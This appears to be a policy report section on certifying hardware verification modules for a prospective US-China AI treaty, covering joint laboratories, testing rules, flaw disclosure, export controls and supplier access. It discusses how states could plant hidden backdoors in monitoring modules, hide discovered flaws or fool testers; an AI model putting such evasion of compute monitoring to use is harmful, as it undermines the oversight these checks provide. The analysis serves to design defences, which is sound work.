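The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in October 2005. In 2017 their regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), agreed on detailed procedures for approving each other's aircraft. The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) covers aeroplanes, helicopters, engines, propellers, balloons and many parts from either country.

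China and the United States each keep their own aviation safety rules. If the CAAC examines a Chinese aircraft against the American rules, the FAA is supposed to treat the finding as its own. The document says this rests on "mutual confidence and trust" in each regulator's competence.

The procedures offer three routes to approval (FAA, 2018). For some products, the importing regulator accepts the exporter's approval. In a streamlined validation, it issues its own approval within 35 working days without a technical review. In a technical validation, its engineers examine parts of the design. They examine a type of product most thoroughly the first time the other country submits one.

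On paper this is deeper recognition than the CCRA offers, but the FAA's list of exceptions is long. FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) lists what its engineers still want to review themselves. For a large Chinese airliner, they would review every requirement on flight performance, handling and electrical wiring, and most of those on engines and onboard equipment. They would also review all later modifications that need a supplementary certificate, and carry out a full technical validation of the first Chinese helicopter, engine, propeller or balloon.

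China's C919, a competitor to the Boeing 737, would have been the obvious test of the agreement. The CAAC certified it in 2022, and it entered service in 2023. The FAA had not started its own certification when ChinaTravelNews reported on the aircraft. COMAC, which makes the C919, has largely avoided seeking American approval because of poor relations between the two governments, according to Air Data News' *EASA test pilots fly China's C919 as COMAC seeks European certification*.

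COMAC has concentrated on Europe instead. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that European test pilots were finishing their flights in July 2026 and had found no major hardware risks, but that the approval date was still unknown. Regulators in Indonesia, Vietnam and Laos, however, accept Chinese certification of COMAC's smaller C909, according to AviTrader (2025).

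Replacement parts are a more modest success. According to AVM Magazine, the CAAC asked the United States during the negotiations to start accepting Chinese-approved parts, and the 2017 procedures allow it. But if a third country designed the aircraft, a part approved solely on the basis of tests and calculations qualifies only when its failure would have little or no effect on safety, so the regulators rely on each other less where a mistake would be more serious.

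The regulators are supposed to review the documents for a sample of each other's past approvals, and can add visits if the results cause concern. If their staff disagree, the dispute goes up through three levels of management, with no outside arbitrator after that. Either regulator can end the arrangement with 60 days' notice.

Both countries also kept the power to ground an aircraft without the other's agreement. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the FAA did. This is a sensible precaution for aircraft, but under an AI treaty, a state that could withdraw modules from service alone could stop the monitoring whenever it liked.

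Aviation regulators also learn from crashes, and treaty inspectors could not count on similar evidence. A crash is public, investigators recover the wreckage, and airlines, makers and governments all want to know the cause. Neither country has much to gain from certifying an aircraft that it knows will crash. A verification module with a hidden function would not fail visibly, because its maker would have designed it to appear to work.

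### Which features would carry over

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who approves the tester or station | What others accept | How error or cheating comes to light | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Member states | The Director-General, after proficiency tests | Analyses of individual samples | Control samples; a second laboratory | China and the United States have two laboratories each; four of the 29 were suspended in March 2026 |
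| CTBTO | Treaty negotiators and the organisation itself | The CTBTO | Signed data from stations | Tamper detectors; stations in other countries | Detected all six North Korean tests; certified its first Chinese station only in 2016 |
| EMVCo | Six card networks | EMVCo | Evaluations of chips and other payment products | Attack tests; later fraud | UnionPay has been an owner since 2013 |
| Global ACI, formerly ILAC | ISO | National accreditors | A laboratory's competence | Peer evaluation every four years | Links both countries, but has not stopped the FCC from excluding Chinese laboratories |
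| FAA and CAAC | Each regulator, for its own market | Each regulator, in its own country | Some approvals in full; others after further review | Sample audits; accidents | Covers some parts; the C919 has no American approval |

The United States does not depend on a Chinese tester's word alone in any of these arrangements when China would gain much from a false answer. The FCC's reliance on Chinese laboratories came closest to this, and the FCC is ending it for that reason.

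The OPCW's use of several laboratories carries over best to AI verification modules. If each laboratory had a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw in a module, and two honest laboratories tested it independently, there would be an 84% chance that at least one would find it. If one of the two lied, the chance would fall to 60%, the same as using the honest laboratory alone. This works only if one laboratory's finding is enough to stop the certificate. That laboratory would have to provide reproducible evidence, because otherwise a state could block its rival's modules by inventing flaws.

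The 84% is probably too high. Laboratories that learned the same methods tend to miss the same flaws, as happened for 14 years with Infineon's chips. A second laboratory catches more of what the first missed if its staff have different training and tools, which is one advantage of pairing an American laboratory with a Chinese one.

Proficiency tests would also work for verification modules as a measure of laboratories' skill. The organisers could plant known flaws in trial modules and see which laboratories found them. But a laboratory that recognised the trial modules could test them carefully and still ignore flaws in a real module from its own government's supplier, so a second laboratory would need to check the real modules too.

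The CTBTO's signatures and tamper detectors would also work for AI modules, but inspectors would need other sources of information to replace its overlapping stations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes much of the International Atomic Energy Agency's success to comparing states' declarations with its own inspectors' findings and open-source information. For AI, inspectors could compare module reports with chip inventories, electricity use and site visits.

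States could reasonably begin by following aviation's example. Each state could repeat all of the other's tests on the first module, publish a list of the areas it still wanted to check itself, and shorten that list as the two sets of results agreed. Conformance tests would come off the list first. Searches for hidden functions should probably stay on it permanently, because failing to find a hidden function is weak evidence that none exists.

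Peer evaluation of accreditors depends most on the tester having no motive to lie. It would still be useful, because both sides need competent laboratories, and CNAS and NVLAP already take part in the same system. Shared ownership like EMVCo's would help rival states write a specification together, but EMVCo's members are also united against card fraud by outsiders, while each state in an AI treaty would mainly suspect the other.

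## How laboratories accredited by both sides could work

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company have each built a link-hashing module to the same specification, and both want to supply data centres in the two countries. Neither government would install the other country's module just because that country's laboratory had approved it. The two governments could still share the testing in several ways, which differ in how many flawed modules pass, how many sound ones are held up, and who learns about a flaw first.

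### Four ways to share the testing

Nobody appears to have published a complete proposal for certifying verification modules in any of these ways. The third column shows which elements are existing practice or published ideas and which are the author's own.

| Form | How a module gets approval | Where the idea comes from | Main weakness between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | One state's certificate is enough for both | Existing practice in trade and in the CCRA; using it for modules is the author's construction | A state can certify its own supplier's backdoor |
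| Two national certificates | Each state tests and certifies the module separately | Existing practice for companies that sell in both countries; using it for a treaty is the author's construction | A state can find a flaw and keep it secret |
| Joint accreditation | Teams from both states test the module in the same laboratory, and both states sign the certificate | The author's construction, with steps from the nuclear procedure of MacArthur, Hauck and Thron | Both states must change their laws and cooperate every day |
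| International designation | An international body chooses the laboratories and issues the certificate | OPCW practice; Aarne and Petrie suggest an international body to standardise the design and oversee production, but the choice of laboratories is the author's addition | The states must first agree on who runs the body |

Mutual recognition is the cheapest arrangement for suppliers. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) describes two phases of mutual recognition agreements for radio equipment. In the first, each country accepts the other's test data. In the second, it also accepts some of the other's product approvals. The FCC takes part in eight of these agreements, none of them with China, and all eight let the United States challenge a foreign certification body and stop recognising it. Under an AI treaty, that right would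 help little if modules with a hidden function had already been installed.

If each country issues its own certificate, neither has to trust the other's testers. The American company would go through something like FIPS 140-3 validation at home and commercial cryptography certification in China, and it could apply for both at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible at present, and recommends that the two countries make progress on AI safety on parallel tracks. Separate certificates fit that approach because each government would keep its own laboratories and laws.

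Separate testing gives each government a reason to hide flaws it could exploit. Suppose an American laboratory discovers that a module bound for Chinese data centres leaks information about the traffic. The US government could certify the module anyway and keep the flaw secret for its intelligence agencies to use. China could do the same with modules bound for American data centres. Joint accreditation makes this harder, because testers from both states would see the measurements.

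An international body could use laboratories in other countries to settle disagreements, but such a body looks a long way off. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the US–China dialogue is likely to take at least one or two years to produce even a loose mixture of expert channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. Separate certificates are therefore the most realistic way to begin. The main reason to move later to joint laboratories would be to stop either state from hiding flaws from the other.

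### What happens when two laboratories disagree

Any arrangement that uses two laboratories needs a rule for combining their results. Suppose, for example, that each laboratory passes 20% of flawed modules and rejects 10% of sound ones, and that their errors are independent.

If a module must pass at both laboratories, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of flawed modules get through. 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sound modules pass, so 19% fail. If a pass from either laboratory is enough, a flawed module fails only when both catch it, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, so 36% of flawed modules get through. Only 1% of sound modules fail.

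If a fifth of submitted designs were flawed, about 1% of certified designs would be flawed under the strict rule and about 8% under the lenient one. A supplier whose sound module fails loses money and time, but can apply again. A flawed module might be installed in thousands of servers before anyone notices, so the strict rule looks better even if the laboratories are honest.

The lenient rule is useless if one laboratory is dishonest. The table's fourth column shows the results when one laboratory passes every flawed module from its own country's suppliers, and the last column shows the results when one laboratory rejects every module from the rival's suppliers. The bottom row adds a laboratory in a third country, with the same error rates, and requires a module to pass at two of the three.

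| Rule | Flawed modules admitted | Sound modules rejected | Flawed modules admitted if one laboratory covers for its own side | Sound modules rejected if one laboratory blocks the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | 4% | 19% | 20% | 100% |
| Either pass is enough | 36% | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Two of three must pass | 10% | 3% | 36% | 19% |

The third laboratory prevents a complete blockade, but a state that wanted a backdoor approved would need to fool only one of the other two. Rivals more worried about backdoors than delays would still require both passes.

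Governments may also want the right to veto modules that pass the tests. Suppose each state vetoes one in five modules from its rival's suppliers, regardless of quality. The strict rule would then reject 35% of those suppliers' sound modules instead of 19%, while the share of flawed modules admitted would fall only from 4% to 3.2%. The veto would make supply much less reliable and hardly improve security.

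The Open Skies Treaty shows how such a veto can work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the treaty as an example of cooperation between rivals. The treaty allows members to fly unarmed observation aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory, and the country below may inspect the aircraft first. Members must also approve new aircraft and sensors together. In September 2018 the United States refused to approve a Russian aircraft with digital sensors, then approved it about a week later. A module supplier with a small budget might not survive a much longer dispute.

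One remedy is to require a laboratory to demonstrate any flaw in front of both teams before its rejection of a module becomes final. Suppose testers can demonstrate 90% of real flaws but only 10% of false alarms. The strict rule would then reject about 2% of sound modules instead of 19%. It would also admit about 14% of flawed modules instead of 4%, because testers would fail to prove some of the flaws they had found. The states could admit fewer flawed modules by giving testers several months to build a demonstration and keeping the module off the market in the meantime.

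All these figures assume that the laboratories' errors are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose no current method can detect the flaw in 10% of flawed modules, and each laboratory still passes 20% of flawed modules overall. Both would pass all the undetectable ones, plus about 1% of the rest, so the strict rule would admit 11% of flawed modules instead of 4%. Requiring a pass from a third laboratory with the same methods would lower this only to 10%. Money spent on new methods would probably help more against a well-hidden backdoor than money spent on another laboratory.

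### One module through a joint laboratory

The procedure below was devised for this report, and its deadlines and quantities are examples. The joint laboratory is in Singapore so that neither state has to send its suppliers' designs to the other's territory. Singapore also already has laboratories that test security products.

A jointly accredited laboratory has an American team and a Chinese team. NVLAP and CNAS, the American and Chinese accreditation bodies, both assess the laboratory, and either can suspend it for incompetence. Each government also needs an agency that can sign certificates on its behalf. Asia Society identifies a gap in both countries between the bodies that know how to evaluate advanced AI and those with the authority to act on the results. The gap should be smaller for modules because NIST and China's State Cryptography Administration already approve security hardware,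 although neither has the authority to decide what counts as a treaty violation.

The American company applies for admission and names its owners, lenders, chip foundry and main component suppliers. Each state then has 30 days to object, but only on grounds listed in the treaty, such as ownership by an intelligence agency. A state cannot object on the basis that the company is based in its rival's country. The company pays its fee into a common fund and has no say in which staff test its module.

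**Design disclosure.** The company gives both teams its source code, circuit designs and chip layout, which they study on computers with no outside connection. Each team also compiles the source code to confirm that it matches the module's software. The foundry can keep its manufacturing recipe secret, but the teams need the layout to compare it with finished chips.

**Choice of samples.** The company makes a first batch of 400 modules and gives the laboratory their serial numbers. The states then draw a shared random number, as they would for the optical gateway, to choose which 60 the laboratory receives, so the company cannot prepare special units for the test. The laboratory uses 40 for the tamper test and four for the other tests. Each state takes five home to dismantle, and the remaining six stay under joint seal in case of a dispute. Dismantling ten modules would give only a 65% chance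 of exposing an alteration present in one in ten, so inspectors would also have to sample modules after installation.

**Testing.** The two teams work separately for 12 weeks, because a team that knew the other's results might check less carefully or repeat the other's mistakes. But working separately also gives a team time to find a flaw and hide it. Every instrument therefore writes its measurements to a sealed record, and an observer from the other state watches each team and reports back only when testing ends. The teams then open their verdicts and records together, so each can see whether the other measured a suspicious signal and left it out of its report. Nobody can record what a tester notices while reading source code, so a team could still hide some flaws.

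If both teams pass the module, the laboratory prepares a certificate that names the specification, the hardware version, the foundry and the exact software. Both states sign it, one with an American algorithm and the other with a Chinese one. An attached list gives the serial number and public key of every module in the batch, so that the verifier can reject reports from any other module. No module that has entered the laboratory goes into a data centre, because testers could have altered it.

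After a module is certified, a correction to its manual needs only a notice to both states. A change anywhere between the optical splitter and the signed report needs new tests and two new signatures. Moving production to another foundry also needs both, even if the design stays the same, because the earlier samples provide no evidence about chips from the new factory. The supplier must also report when it replaces a part that has gone out of production, since such replacements are common and a dishonest supplier could use one to hide tampering.

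**Withdrawal.** Suppose that two years later the Chinese team finds a serious flaw. The laboratory notifies both governments at the same time, and either can immediately stop new installations. If the flaw lets a prover falsify reports, modules already in use keep running, and the verifier gets extra inspections until the company repairs the modules. If the flaw leaks the prover's secrets, the prover may disconnect the modules at once but must install certified replacements within 72 hours.

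The data centre would need spare modules already on site to cover those 72 hours, preferably from a different supplier, since spares of the same model would have the same flaw. The prover could not rely on recordings instead, because a single cable at full speed carries about 17 petabytes a day in both directions, and without the module's hashes the verifier could not tell whether the recordings were genuine.

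### Who pays the testers

In ordinary certification the supplier chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. In June 2026 the FCC began proceedings against a test laboratory that it said had apparently given false results deliberately and repeatedly (FCC, 2026).

A common fund removes much of this incentive, and experimental evidence supports the approach. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists led by Esther Duflo changed how pollution audits worked for a group of industrial plants. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to plants at random, and other staff repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit than auditors chosen and paid by the plants. The plants also reduced their pollution.

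Pollution auditors mostly face pressure from their customers, while module testers would also face pressure from their own governments. A common fund would not stop a government from promoting loyal testers and dismissing honest ones. It would also let either state close the laboratory by refusing to pay its share. The treaty could require both states to pay two years in advance, and allow the laboratory to finish its current evaluations even if a state withheld its next payment.

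The FCC has also added confidential channels for people in the industry to report violations. A joint laboratory would benefit from a similar channel, preferably run by the host country, because a tester could hardly report interference by either government to that government.

### Keeping design secrets

Companies would worry about showing an unreleased product to testers from a rival state. Even if the design were open, the chip layout and the laboratory's list of weaknesses would still be valuable.

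Offline computers and searches at the door would help prevent leaks, but testers would still remember what they learned, and both states should assume that some of the staff worked for intelligence services. The safest protection is to keep secrets out of the module. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A module that only hashes traffic could also be explained without revealing secrets, but a guarantee processor inside Nvidia's latest chip probably could not, because the testers would need to learn how the chip itself works.

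The laboratory's own equipment also needs protection. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. If someone altered the reference program that calculates the correct hashes, every unaltered module would fail and an altered one might pass. Each team should therefore write its own reference program, and the teams should compare results before testing begins.

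### Who hears about a flaw first

Chinese and American rules treat newly found flaws very differently, and either set could send them to an intelligence service.

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Western researchers have reported that the ministry shares these reports with a body linked to the Ministry of State Security. The rules also bar people who find a flaw in another company's product from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If this ban applied to the Chinese team in Singapore, its members could tell the American supplier about a flaw but not the US government.

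The United States has no equivalent general duty for companies to report flaws to the government. When an agency learns of an unpublished flaw, a committee of agencies decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for use in intelligence or police work. The published rules, from 2017, favour disclosure. But the NSA provides the committee's secretariat, and outsiders rarely learn about individual decisions.

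| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Must the maker tell the government? | Yes, within two days | Generally not |
| Who decides what happens next? | The ministry and the agencies that receive its reports | A committee of agencies, including intelligence agencies |
| Could the state use the flaw before a repair? | Yes, if the report reaches an intelligence service | Yes, if the committee decides to keep it secret |

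European law could involve more governments. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A supplier that sold the same module in Europe might therefore have to tell European authorities about an attack before the treaty partners had agreed on a response.

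A treaty would need its own rule overriding national ones. The laboratory could send the same notice to both governments and the supplier at the same time, and neither government could use a national procedure to delay it. The incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 could carry these notices if they extended it to flaws that had not yet caused an incident.

If both governments learned of a flaw at the same time, either could still exploit it before the repair, but the other would know what to look for. The prover could disconnect a leaking module, and the verifier could ask for more inspections. Under two separate national certificates, the state that found the flaw could exploit it for years without the other knowing it existed.

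### Legal barriers to a shared laboratory

American regulators are increasingly unwilling to recognize laboratories with any connection to the Chinese state. In February 2026, the FCC withdrew its recognition of four laboratories in mainland China because of their ties to the Chinese government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* (2026). By the end of April, the FCC (2026) had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories under its 2025 rules. These decisions came before the October vote to exclude every laboratory in China, starting in December 2028.

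*FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray 2026) reports that in November the regulator removed SGS-CSTC Shenzhen, which belongs to a joint venture between the Swiss testing company SGS and a Chinese state-owned partner. This is the most worrying case for a joint laboratory. A respected foreign co-owner did not prevent the removal, and a laboratory that the Chinese government deliberately helped to own and staff would have even less chance of being accepted under the same rules.

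The FCC's restrictions might not apply to verification modules. They cover equipment that needs FCC certification, such as phones. Makers of many wired devices can instead declare for themselves that their products meet the radio rules, and this would probably be true of a module without a transmitter. The US government could also exempt a treaty laboratory, but officials would have to explain why a laboratory whose ownership barred it from testing phones could test devices that monitor the country's most sensitive data centres.

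China has retaliated against American certifiers and testers. In August 2026 it suspended the authority of US-based certification bodies to carry out follow-up factory inspections for China's compulsory product certificates (Xinhua's *China Focus*, 2026), with immediate effect (People's Daily Online's *China suspends CCC follow-up inspections by U.S.-based certification bodies*, 2026). On the same day, it banned organisations and individuals on its territory from dealing with Compliance Testing, an American company that it accused of helping the FCC (Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list*, 2026). Treaty modules would also need repeated factory inspections, so the treaty would have to protect inspectors and testing companies from trade disputes.

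China nevertheless says it wants mutual recognition. After the FCC's October vote, China's commerce ministry said that it had repeatedly proposed talks on a bilateral agreement and that the United States had responded negatively, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). An agreement on ordinary electronics would not cover hidden functions or attacks by governments, but it would give officials practice in handling disputed test results before they had to do so for a treaty.

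The European Union's direction is less clear. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the law behind the EUCC certification scheme. The proposal follows on from the EU's 2020 measures for securing 5G networks (Charalambous and Michael, 2026, *The spotlight on suppliers*). Member states have reportedly abandoned a provision that would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). But Chinese equipment makers, including Huawei, would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports.

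It is unclear how the final law will affect Chinese companies that want European certificates, or European laboratories with Chinese staff. Without country designations, hosting a joint laboratory would be easier for an EU member than under the original proposal.

Export controls would apply to the design itself. Bucknall and colleagues note that American researchers may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which includes some encryption software. American law can also treat showing a controlled design to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. Asia Society reports that a 2026 American government order based on export-control rules barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

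Published information is generally outside export controls, which is another advantage of an open specification and design. Unpublished layouts, factory details and test reports might still need licences. A joint laboratory could not work if each new file had to wait for a separate licensing decision, so both governments would have to issue a general licence for the laboratory before it opened. Moving the laboratory to Singapore would not remove the need for a licence, because sending American technology there and showing it to Chinese testers could both count as exports.

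### Research that both sides could trust

Researchers in both countries have started to discuss how their governments could develop verification methods together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published in November, examines how governments could turn general goals for AI into checkable claims. It discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how to advance "mutually trusted R&D". The researchers add that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

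Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that verification "cannot be a one-off certificate" and must be continuous, independent and jointly designed. The article is about testing AI models, which change much faster than hardware, but its argument also supports repeated sampling of installed modules. Dong rejects the idea that the United States and China must build trust before they cooperate, since Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other. Dong also objects that American institutions write most AI safety standards for American companies' products. A laboratory that invited Chinese testers only after Americans had written the specification would probably face the same objection.

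In a related proposal, IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the more suitable areas of AI safety for cooperation between rivals. They judge each area by whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to cause harm. Research on hashing network traffic does not make AI models more capable, but it carries more risk of exposing information or enabling harm if the researchers use real data-centre equipment.

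The two countries could therefore begin with a test bench that contains no secrets. American and Chinese researchers could agree on a small part of the link-hashing specification, build separate modules from reprogrammable chips that anyone can buy, and test them with artificial traffic. They could then exchange modules and try to break each other's. If both groups published their designs from the start, the project would avoid many of the export-control problems. The researchers would also measure error rates to replace the invented figures of 20% and 10%, and learn how often American and Chinese testers miss the same flaw.

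Such a project would still need lasting support. The two governments held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the dialogue's reliance on diplomats and White House staff instead of institutions with technical expertise and authority. Standing bodies such as NIST and CNAS would be better able to keep a test bench running after an election, if their governments allowed them to work together.

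## Whether certification would open supply beyond the chip vendors

A small company's module could pass every test at a joint American and Chinese laboratory, and the company could still have no way to connect it to the chips. Independent makers of telephone equipment in the United States had the same problem. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban customers from attaching other firms' equipment to its lines, but AT&T then made those customers rent a protective box from it. The market only really opened in the late 1970s, when the FCC let people connect a device directly, through a standard plug, once its maker had registered tests showing that it would not harm the network.

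Certification worked for telephone equipment because the FCC had also forced AT&T to allow other companies' equipment to connect to its network, and because the plug design was public. A treaty that created only a certificate would leave new suppliers of verification modules in roughly the same position as independent telephone makers in 1970.

### What stays in the chip maker's hands

A certificate gives buyers evidence of quality when they would not take a new supplier's word for it. It also lets the supplier sell to customers who may buy only certified products. Cankaya notes that Endace, a New Zealand maker of equipment that records network traffic, obtained certification for US defence networks in December 2024. A treaty could go further and require data-centre operators to accept any certified module.

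The chip maker would still control several things the supplier needs, including access to the chip's memory. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode denied that access to third-party devices.

Another is knowledge of the chip's connections. A technician can split an optical cable with a simple piece of glass, but the fastest links between neighbouring chips often run over copper, which nobody can split passively at these speeds. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes two ways round this. The maker of the network switch could add an outlet for copied traffic inside the switch chip, or the maker of a retimer, a small chip that cleans up a signal and sends it on, could add one there. The retimer option would add a delay of at least about 60 billionths of a second at every hop. Either way, a component maker would have to change its product, and Cankaya expects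 at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

Signing keys are a harder barrier. Accelerators with secure boot run only firmware signed by the right manufacturer. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each of its AI chips, and some would be very well suited to running monitoring software. An independent company could write that software and have both countries certify it, but the chip would not run it without Nvidia's signature. FlexHEG devices also need a directory of one another's public keys, which the accelerator's manufacturer would normally provide. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state monitoring production publish its own directory, so that outsiders can compare them.

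Warranty terms may also be a serious obstacle, because hardware in large clusters fails often. While Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia chips, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware problems. If every server had contained another firm's module, the chip maker could have blamed the module for some of these failures and refused to replace the chips. It is unclear whether any chip maker would do so. A laboratory could measure how often the module fails, which would help the operator dispute a refusal, but only a contract or a law could keep the warranty in force.

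### Five places to attach a module

How much these obstacles matter depends on where the module sits. The following order, from least vendor help needed to most, is based on Petrie and Aarne's descriptions, though they do not rank the positions this way themselves.

| Attachment point | What an outside firm can do alone | What it needs from the chip maker | How far certification alone would open supply |
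|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | Replace the card and observe traffic to the wider cluster | Permission to read the chip's memory, if the rules require it | Furthest |
| Management module | Replace a plug-in part that follows a published standard; read the server's power use | Exact dimensions for some servers; permission to read memory | Quite far, but for a module that sees little |
| Expansion card | Put a card in a spare slot | Permission to read memory, without which the card has little to check | A little |
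| Memory | Very little, unless it makes the memory or supplies a company that does | Joint design and testing of the memory and the chip | Hardly at all |
| On-chip block | Design the block and offer a licence | Integration, manufacture and firmware signatures | Not at all |

The network card is the position most open to new suppliers because it already carries the traffic that a module would check. But its maker would have to satisfy the operator as well as the chip vendor. Large cloud companies have their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, and Petrie and Aarne think that replacing these with a flexHEG version would be possible but costly. Nvidia also sells network cards, so a new supplier would be competing with the chip vendor even here.

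The management module is easier to swap because it has little effect on the accelerator's performance. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked accelerators, the module is 10% smaller than the standard one but uses the same electrical connections, so an outside firm could make one that fits. But the module is outside the main data path, which means an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

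An NVL72 may have room for an expansion card, since each tray has eight slots for storage drives and some may be empty. But whether the card can collect any useful data depends on the chip vendor.

High-bandwidth memory is a technically attractive place for a verification module, because it holds the model while the chip works on it and is similar across different makers' accelerators. However, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A certificate would not help a start-up become a fourth manufacturer, though it might lead one of the three to buy the start-up's design, which would widen the choice of designers but not of manufacturers.

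When a verification module is a block inside the accelerator, the chip vendor decides whether to include it and whose design to use. An outside firm could still sell its design to several vendors, and a certificate might help persuade them to use it. But data centres would still have to buy the module through the chip vendors.

A module on an optical link, such as the link-hashing module, avoids most of this dependence because it needs the operator's permission but no help from the chip vendor. Cankaya estimates that equipment to tap the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, and that tapping the optical links inside it would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. A module this far from the chip provides less information about the computation, so a treaty meant to allow many suppliers would need rules that inspectors can check from network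 traffic. A limit on an individual chip's arithmetic would shift more of the work back to the chip vendors.

### The cost per module

The government fees under FIPS 140-3 would not keep any supplier out of the market. They total $24,500 for a new Level 4 module, which is $24.50 per unit for a supplier that sells 1,000 units and about 25 cents per unit for one that sells 100,000.

The laboratory's price, later design changes and the wait before sales matter much more. In the table, a first evaluation costs $500,000 including government fees, the supplier makes four changes during the life of the certificate at $100,000 each, and it pays ten people $200,000 a year during a two-year wait. These three assumptions are illustrative, since nobody has evaluated such a module.

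| Cost | Total | Per module, 1,000 sold | Per module, 100,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | $500,000 | $500 | $5 |
| Four design changes | $400,000 | $400 | $4 |
| Staff during the wait | $4,000,000 | $4,000 | $40 |
| **Total** | **$4,900,000** | **$4,900** | **$49** |

If an accelerator and its share of the data centre cost $40,000, Petrie and Aarne's lower limit of 1% would allow $400 for a module on each accelerator. The small supplier would exceed that with the first evaluation alone. The large supplier would spend about an eighth of it on certification and waiting.

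Separate Chinese certification would add a second evaluation and four more retests. If these cost the same as the first set, the small supplier's total would rise to $5,800 per module and the large supplier's to $58. If the two processes ran one after the other, suppliers would spend far more on extra salaries than on extra tests. A joint laboratory would therefore help new suppliers mainly by saving time.

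The market could be large enough for several big suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 100,000 modules would cover 0.5% of them at one module per chip. A supplier of modules for network links would sell fewer units, but each could monitor many chips. If one module covered 200 accelerators, the small supplier's $4,900 per module would be $24.50 per accelerator, well within the 1% limit. This is another reason for a small firm to start with network links rather than a part for every chip.

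### Several makers, and how independent they are

Having several makers could improve security because a flaw in one product need not affect the others. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting guarantee processors from three manufacturers in the same device, giving them the same instructions, and accepting the answer that at least two produce.

Suppose each of three modules has a 10% chance of a flaw that lets the prover falsify its reports, and the flaws are independent. The chance that exactly two modules are flawed is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three are is 0.1³ = 0.1%. There is therefore a 2.8% chance that the prover could control a majority vote, compared with a 10% chance that it could falsify the reports of a single module.

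If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw common to all three modules, the prover wins whenever that flaw exists and in 2.8% of the remaining cases, so its chance of winning rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7%. These numbers are illustrative, but with other numbers too, most of the remaining risk comes from whatever the modules share. Increasing the number of makers to five, with three needed for a majority, would lower the 7.7% only to 5.8%, while keeping three makers and halving the chance of a common flaw would lower it to 5.2%.

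Voting does nothing against leaks, because one leaking module is enough. If the same percentages applied to flaws that reveal secrets, the prover would be worse off with three makers than with one:

| Chance of failure | One module | Three modules |
|---|---|---|
| False reports succeed, independent flaws only | 10% | 2.8% |
| False reports succeed, with a 5% common flaw | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Secrets leak, independent flaws only | 10% | 27.1% |
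| Secrets leak, with a 5% common flaw | 14.5% | 30.7% |

A prover would have good reason to object to this. Letting the prover check everything the modules send, as the optical gateway does, would remove much of the extra risk. Petrie and Aarne also warn that adding processors could make the accelerator easier to sabotage through a single compromised processor.

Buying modules from three different suppliers is weak evidence that the modules will fail independently, because people who work separately still find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program from one specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

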